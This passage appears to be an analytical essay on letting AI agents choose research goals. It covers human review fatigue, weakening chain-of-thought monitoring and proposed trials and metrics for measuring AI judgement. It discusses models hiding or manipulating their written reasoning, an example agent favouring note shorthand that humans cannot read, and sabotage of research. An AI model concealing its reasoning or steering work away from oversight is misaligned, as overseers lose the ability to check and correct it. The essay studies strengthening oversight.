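People can have the final say on every goal and still have little influence. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more for people to judge. A research director who spends ten hours a week on proposals can give twenty of them half an hour each. If agents send her two hundred, she has three minutes for each.

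She could have an agent draw up a shortlist of five. She would have time to read them carefully and choose freely, but the agent would already have rejected the other 195. If the shortlist in the earlier example had left out the checking tool, she would not have seen it, however carefully she read. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about safety evidence. If an agent selects a few key papers, people have less evidence to combine, but they must trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

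The agent's recommendation can also influence her choice within the shortlist. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. Even professional analysts mostly followed the agent's preference in Anthropic's randomised trial.

She may also approve plans that she doesn't fully understand. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. This is riskier when the plan covers a year of research, because it has to leave much more undecided. Bowkis and colleagues expect that human researchers will eventually act like a funding body, steering and allocating resources while agents propose the directions and even the measures of success. But funding bodies rely on reviewers who do similar research, and there would be few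 such reviewers if agents did nearly all of it.

### How people review agents' plans and actions

The most detailed figures on how people respond to agents' proposals come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude's requests for permission to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. This difference is encouraging for anyone who wants people to keep authority over goals.

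The high approval rate for actions could mean that most of them are harmless. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

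The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to promote a product feature that replaces manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the decline over a session fits a warning in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

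Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It can take over much of this work because developers can describe many dangerous commands in advance, such as those that destroy data or send secrets outside the company. Dangerous research goals would be far harder to describe in advance. In the earlier example, letting agents keep shorter notes sounds harmless, and the objection to it depends on what the company wants from its agents.

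The 39 per cent figure also offers limited reassurance because it doesn't show whether users rejected the right plans. Some may have rejected good ones because they wanted a small change or had changed their minds. Poor approvals may also take longer to discover in research, where a director might not recognise a poor programme for a year, than in coding, where a user may notice a poor plan within the hour.

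*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that tools distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Research goals need the same distinction. If the director turns down the shorthand project without explaining why, the agents may propose another way of compressing their notes next month. She could reject a dozen such projects and then approve another because she was tired or didn't recognise it as the same approach.

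Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, rotating reviewers, and maintaining their skills. For research goals, the director could write down her own priorities before seeing the agent's. The laboratory could also add a few of the agent's rejects, chosen at random and unmarked, to each shortlist. If she often preferred the rejects, the agent would be filtering out work she wanted. These measures would use up some of the time saved by delegating.

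### Why good alignment research is hard to recognise

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, people check whether a clear measure improved. Much work on capabilities is like this.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was interesting, how to interpret it and what it predicts. Biology and physics work this way, and so does much alignment research.
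- In "conceptual research", no experiment or proof can settle the matter before people have to rely on the answer, so they can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is his main example, and in alignment he includes theories of how AI might become dangerous and overall strategies for preventing it.

He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of judging such work. Their record with conceptual research is much weaker. Choosing goals for alignment research seems to be at least partly conceptual, since he says conceptual work can help decide between empirical projects. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

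Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith therefore asks whose standard an AI system would have to meet to count as matching top human experts. A developer who trained a system to choose projects as experts do would have to decide which experts to copy, and so whose priorities the system would follow.

Mistakes in alignment research may also do more harm than mistakes in other fields. A company can usually retry a failed capabilities project, but it may not get another chance if it deploys a dangerous model because of a flawed safety argument. In a reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that capabilities work can ultimately be judged by objective measures such as revenue, but alignment work only by human judgement, which may be faulty. The reader concluded that alignment research might be inherently harder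 to automate, however hard people try.

When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can examine where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be weak evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence. People would depend heavily on this kind of evidence about an AI system if it proposed a research goal whose results were years away.

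One important source of such evidence is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki calls monitoring this reasoning OpenAI's primary bet. The company tries not to train on it, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But he says OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, they have become better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything out. If an agent with influence over research goals favoured projects like the shorthand notes, people would lose still more of this evidence.

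Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first, then use it to test ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could train a model without recent string theory results, then see whether physicists from other fields could use it to reproduce those results, even though they couldn't judge such work well themselves. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because nobody can directly check whether a method that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them. That objection seems especially serious for choosing goals, since nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out.

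### Pachocki's case for doing both

Pachocki sees two ways to keep automated research under control. Companies can direct it towards alignment and monitoring while finding ways to keep people involved, or they can coordinate to slow down. He favours combining them, with mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The strongest reason Pachocki sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, since the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. That is a little unfair, because other developers' systems could be dangerous even if OpenAI stopped. But Pachocki's argument gets weaker the more OpenAI's progress pushes those developers to go faster, and he pursues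 recursive self-improvement because of the need to stay at the frontier.

He writes that the core challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". That description would also cover the director with three minutes for each proposal, because the essay doesn't specify which decisions people must keep or what they would need to understand to make them well. His demand that confidence in safety should limit scaling is more useful, because it gives someone grounds to refuse further scaling. Outside auditors could enforce such a refusal if they had the power to stop the work and the company's agents didn't select the evidence they see.

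## What evidence would show that the gap is closing?

Before an auditor could judge whether a laboratory is right to let AI systems choose its research goals, somebody would have to find out whether they choose as well as people do. No study has yet measured this directly. A valid test would need to meet four conditions:

- The model chooses the problem itself, from options that people haven't already narrowed to a few.
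- Somebody carries out the choice, because opinions of untried ideas are a poor guide to results.
- Outsiders judge the outcome without knowing who made the choice.
- Human researchers face the same choice with the same budget.

Every study so far misses at least one of these. The 129-moment test started from investigations that already had a goal, and nobody tried the models' suggestions. The agents that found the enzyme system picked their own leads, but no biologists chose from the same 200,000 genes. Si and colleagues' execution study comes closest, but its organisers fixed the topics.

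It is easy to neglect the comparison with human researchers. If 30 per cent of a model's projects prove worthwhile, that is excellent in a field where leading researchers manage 20 per cent, but poor in one where they manage 50.

### A trial with equal budgets

A research funder could run a trial that meets all four conditions:

1. It recruits 89 researchers who already choose projects for a team, and sets up 89 runs of AI agents using models from several companies. The only brief is to find something worth knowing about how to make language models more useful or safer.
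2. Each researcher and each agent run has a week and $2,000 for reading and small tests, then submits four proposals. That makes 356 from each side. The researchers get no AI advice on what to study, since people tend to adopt an agent's preference.
3. An editor rewrites all the proposals in one style and removes any sign of where they came from.
4. The funder assigns the 712 projects at random to teams of researchers and agents. Every team has three months and $15,000 of computing. It may change the method but not the question.
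5. A year after the work ends, three outside reviewers read each result and learn what it cost. They say whether, knowing what they now know, they would have paid for it. A project succeeds if at least two say yes.

An agent may spend its $2,000 generating a thousand ideas and discarding nearly all of them. Using its speed this way is fair as long as it also makes the final selection. The year's delay lets reviewers see whether anyone used a result. Reviewers should also guess who proposed each project, so the funder can check that they were blind to the source.

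Reviewers' answers depend on their own values as well as the agents' ability, because one reviewer may think a result worth paying for and another may think it worthless. The funder should therefore recruit reviewers with different priorities and publish their verdicts separately. If reviewers who care about products rated the agents' projects highly and reviewers who care about safety rated them poorly, the agents would probably differ from people more in what they value than in how well they choose projects.

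It would also help to carry out some projects drawn at random from the ideas that researchers and agents considered and rejected. If these did as well as the chosen projects, choosing would have made no detectable difference, and the trial would provide little evidence about anyone's judgement. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on AI R&D tasks. Including a mixed group of choosers would test whether people still add anything, which is the question a laboratory faces. But as Chan and colleagues point out, the answer depends on how people and agents work together. If the mixed teams do best, this shows that human oversight is improving the results when people mostly review the agents' choices, but it shows little about oversight when the two mostly work side by side.

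### How many projects the trial needs

Suppose that 30 per cent of the researchers' projects succeed and 40 per cent of the agents' do. The funder wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference (80 per cent power), and at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when none exists. With p₁ and p₂ for the two success rates and p̄ for their average, the number of projects needed in each group is

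n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For 30 and 40 per cent, the numerator is about 3.56 and the denominator is 0.01, so each group needs 356 projects. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of projects needed.

| Success rates to tell apart | Projects per group |
|---|---|
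| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,377 |

Computing for 712 projects would cost about $10.7 million. A university would struggle to pay this, but it is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Skilled labour would be harder to find. Even at the execution study's 103 hours per idea, the projects would take about 73,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work for one person.

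The formula assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, but agents built on the same model tend to have similar ideas, so their projects may fail together. If the agents' proposals fell into clusters of eight related ideas, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results within a cluster, the funder would need 1.7 times as many agent proposals, or about 605.

A trial that finds no difference doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. To claim that agents now choose as well as people, the funder has to rule out a shortfall of some stated size. If both groups really succeed 30 per cent of the time, ruling out a shortfall of more than 10 percentage points takes about 330 projects per group, and ruling out one of more than 5 points takes about 1,320.

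All these figures give every success equal weight, but some research successes may be worth far more than others. Suppose an ordinary success is worth 1 unit and a rare breakthrough adds another 100. Researchers get ordinary successes 30 per cent of the time and breakthroughs 2 per cent of the time, for an average of 2.3 units per project. Agents get ordinary successes 40 per cent of the time but breakthroughs only 1 per cent, for an average of 1.4. The agents would probably be judged better at choosing in the trial, even though their projects were worth about 40 per cent less.

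The trial would still be too small if it counted only breakthroughs. If 2 per cent of the researchers' projects and 1 per cent of the agents' produced breakthroughs, 356 projects each would yield about seven for the researchers and four for the agents, and the agents would match or beat the researchers roughly one time in six. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,300 projects per group. Comparing the average value of projects is no easier, because a single lucky project can decide the result. If Anthropic is right that most AI progress is incremental, payoffs are more even and this problem is smaller.

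The trial would also take at least 15 months, and by then its results would be about models that nobody used any more. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 was Opus 4.5, and by September 2026 it had released Opus 5.5. The funder could add a new group of agents every few months, but some of the problems the researchers picked at the start would be out of date by then.

### Cheaper trials and what they give up

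Reviewers could rate the proposals within weeks if nobody had to carry them out, but carrying them out is the most important condition. Agents could instead carry out very small projects. At $282 each, the average cost of a run on Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, 712 projects would cost about $200,000, but proposers could choose only problems that fit on one processor. Evaluators could also give a model the literature up to some past date and see whether it picks the problems that later led to useful results. But nobody would know what the neglected problems would have produced, and the model might have learned the outcomes in training.

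Randomising decisions that a laboratory has to make anyway would probably give the best evidence for the effort involved. The laboratory's research director and a model each choose which of two projects to fund. The laboratory funds their choice if they agree and tosses a coin if they disagree. Nobody on the project team learns whose choice won the toss.

This needs far fewer projects because any difference in judgement has to come from the disagreements. Suppose the two agree on 60 per cent of decisions, and following the model every time would raise the overall success rate by 10 points. In the other 40 per cent, the model's choices must then succeed 25 points more often. Distinguishing a 30 per cent success rate from a 55 per cent one takes 61 projects per group, or 122 disagreements, which would require about 305 decisions.

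The laboratory does not meet two of the four conditions unless it hires outside reviewers and lets the model add its own projects to the list. Otherwise, the model usually chooses between two projects that people have drawn up, rather than from an open field, and insiders judge the results.

### Four indicators a laboratory could track

Laboratories could also collect weaker evidence as they work. The table lists the results that would count for or against the gap closing.

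| Indicator | The gap is closing if | It isn't if |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of experimental results, recorded beforehand | Models forecast better than researchers on experiments they didn't choose, including unfamiliar kinds | Models do no better than always quoting the average success rate |
| Outside raters' scores for Epoch AI's "Decide" tasks | AI comes to do most of the work in these decisions, and they turn out at least as well as before | Scores for these tasks stay low while the others rise, or rise while decisions get worse |
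| Priorities that people overrule, with a random share carried out anyway | The overruled projects do as well as those people chose in their place | They do clearly worse |
| Projects that models abandon, with a random share continued | Models drop most doomed projects early and few good ones | They drop good and doomed projects about equally often |

A laboratory can score forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If 30 per cent of experiments succeed, a model that forecasts 30 per cent every time averages 0.21. That model is perfectly calibrated but shows no judgement about which experiments will succeed. A model that forecasts 60 per cent before each success and 15 per cent before each failure averages 0.06.

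A model that forecasts the results of experiments it chose itself can improve its score by choosing ones with obvious results. An experiment with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information, while one whose outcome is 99 per cent certain yields 0.08 of a bit. The model's scores might therefore rise while the research it proposes becomes less informative. Having it forecast other people's experiments prevents this, but it could still predict every result correctly without knowing which results were worth having.

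Raters of the "Decide" tasks would need evidence of what happened. Epoch AI suggests sorting a company's internal records of AI use by purpose, with "deciding what experiment to run next" as one category. Chan and colleagues propose surveying researchers whenever the company makes a high-stakes decision, such as setting a research agenda or starting a large training run, and including the questions in the existing sign-off. Researchers would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. These questions distinguish kinds of influence that a single level from 0 to 5 combines, such as writing the options and recommending one of them.

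Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations, and that the survey answers don't show whether the decisions were good. A rising score could mean that models choose better, or that a company in a hurry has started to accept poor choices. Epoch AI adds that its list describes how people do research now. If AI systems made progress by a different route, raters could go on giving low scores for tasks that no longer mattered.

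The rate at which people overrule a model's priorities is almost meaningless alone, because it falls if the model improves but also if reviewers get tired or the model learns what they like to read. The laboratory can check the reviewers' judgement by carrying out a random share of the overruled projects and counting how many succeed. The numbers will be small at first. If 6 of 20 overruled projects succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. A large difference between groups would show up sooner, since distinguishing a 20 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one takes only 39 projects per group.

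People also reject projects that they expect to succeed. In the earlier example, managers would have rejected the compressed shorthand for agents' notes because it would make the notes unreadable. The shorthand would have worked technically, so this indicator would count the rejection as a mistake. Reviewers should therefore record whether they rejected a project because they doubted it would work or because they didn't want it to work. The laboratory should draw the random share only from projects rejected for the first reason, and should never carry out a project that someone rejected as dangerous.

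Abandoned projects need a similar check, because a laboratory that drops a project doesn't find out whether it would have worked. Suppose that 30 of 100 projects would succeed if people persisted. A model that drops projects at random is right 70 per cent of the time on average. If a model drops 60 projects and 54 of them would have failed, it is right 90 per cent of the time, but it has still dropped 6 of the 30 that would have succeeded. The laboratory needs both figures, and the date of each decision, since dropping a doomed project in its last week saves little.

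Continuing one in ten abandoned projects would supply the missing data on how such projects turn out, and this has become practical now that agents can do the work. However, a team that knows its project was abandoned may put in less effort, and if the project fails as a result, the model will look right even if it was wrong. The laboratory should therefore mix these projects with ordinary ones and not tell the teams which are which.

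### Fourteen metrics for automated AI research

The survey of high-stakes decisions is one of 14 metrics in Chan and colleagues' March 2026 paper. The metrics cover how far companies have automated AI R&D, how fast AI is progressing, and whether oversight is keeping up. Only a few concern who chooses the goals or how good those choices are.

| How companies would collect them | Metrics | Use for judging choice of goals |
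|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI R&D tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency | The first two, if the tasks include picking which ideas to test |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | The second shows AI's influence on decisions, though not their quality |
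| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output under different levels of review; attempts by AI to subvert research | Time spent setting directions, if the categories separate it |
| Records of the organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; distribution of computing power; computing's share of R&D spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | The lists show who has authority |

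Chan and colleagues say that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering rather than the ability to generate and prioritise ideas. They also warn against relying on any single metric. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

Published lists of what agents may do without permission are among the easiest kinds of evidence to start with. If a company's list showed that agents may start an experiment under a certain cost but not open a new line of research, readers would know which of these decisions needs a person's approval. They still wouldn't know whether the agents would choose good lines of research, or whether the person ever refused a request.

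Growth in a company's research staff could mislead observers into thinking the gap isn't closing. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. A company might therefore hire more researchers to set directions even while its agents were getting better at setting them.

### Would new evidence settle the disagreement?

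CSET's January 2026 report draws on a July 2025 workshop of researchers from leading AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards systems far beyond human ability, or slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important things. The report concludes that data on automation may not settle this disagreement, because each side can explain why events that go against its view are temporary.

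In the report's first example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while optimists could blame the software that connected the model to the screen. In the second, models automate more research tasks. Optimists expect this to speed up the automation of the rest, but sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

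Judgement over goals fits this pattern well. In one of the report's scenarios, Amdahl's law limits the pace of progress because AI can't come up with new research programmes. In another, which the report calls the "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Someone who held the expanding pie view could accept that agents had matched people in the 712-project trial and still expect people to stay central, because people would have moved on to harder choices by the time the results came out.

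CSET also arranges the tasks of AI R&D on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. In January the workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They suggested that one for ideation might measure how well a model finds ways to improve another model's score on some metric. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, which came out in the autumn, largely fits that description. But CSET warns that there may be little data on the top rung, which includes setting directions and priorities, until shortly before full automation.

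As a partial substitute, the report suggests measuring how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. That works only if the rungs are alike, and a model has far less to learn from in choosing a research programme than in coding. A sceptic would expect progress to slow near the top, so measuring the lower rungs can't settle the argument.

Trials like these would be more persuasive if both sides wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds. Either side could still explain away the outcome, but it would have to contradict what it had written. Some members of the two camps might agree to this, since people from both published a list of points of agreement after the workshop.

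### What companies have promised to publish

Anthropic has made the clearest promises. In May 2026, its *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* committed the company's research institute to sharing more detail about how AI had sped up its work. It left open how to measure the overall speed of AI R&D and which measures might give early warning of recursive self-improvement. When the company published its R&D Automation Index in September, it shared its methods to encourage other companies to do the same and said it would keep publishing such measurements, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

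None of these promises specifically covers the choice of goals. CSET noted in January that California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice also do little to make indicators of automated R&D public. Chan and colleagues think information on AI's part in high-stakes decisions is too sensitive for companies to publish freely, because it would reveal their strategy. They suggest reporting it to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

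Outsiders have begun to check some of Anthropic's claims. The company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It says they will monitor key metrics such as those it published in September. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR's assessment in November was separate and began well before that plan. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against its safety policy.

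METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than from fully autonomous contributions, with some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The speed-up is only indirect evidence about judgement over goals, because a company could double its pace whether people made all the choices or agents made many of them.

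METR's assessment of Anthropic showed the value of an outside check. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

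It also supported CSET's warning about evidence. METR had weeks of access, yet its view of what might hold back progress changed several times. Researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic later redacted, and the public has even less evidence than they had.

METR examined records close to those a study of goals would need. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and it includes both internal documents on autonomous research contributions and the attribution of progress to specific staff. If Anthropic also recorded whether a person or an agent first proposed each project, embedded evaluators could track how both kinds turned out. They could also draw the random share of overruled projects themselves, so that neither managers nor agents picked the sample. The success rates would be far less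 sensitive than most of what Anthropic redacted, because evaluators could publish them without revealing what any project was about.
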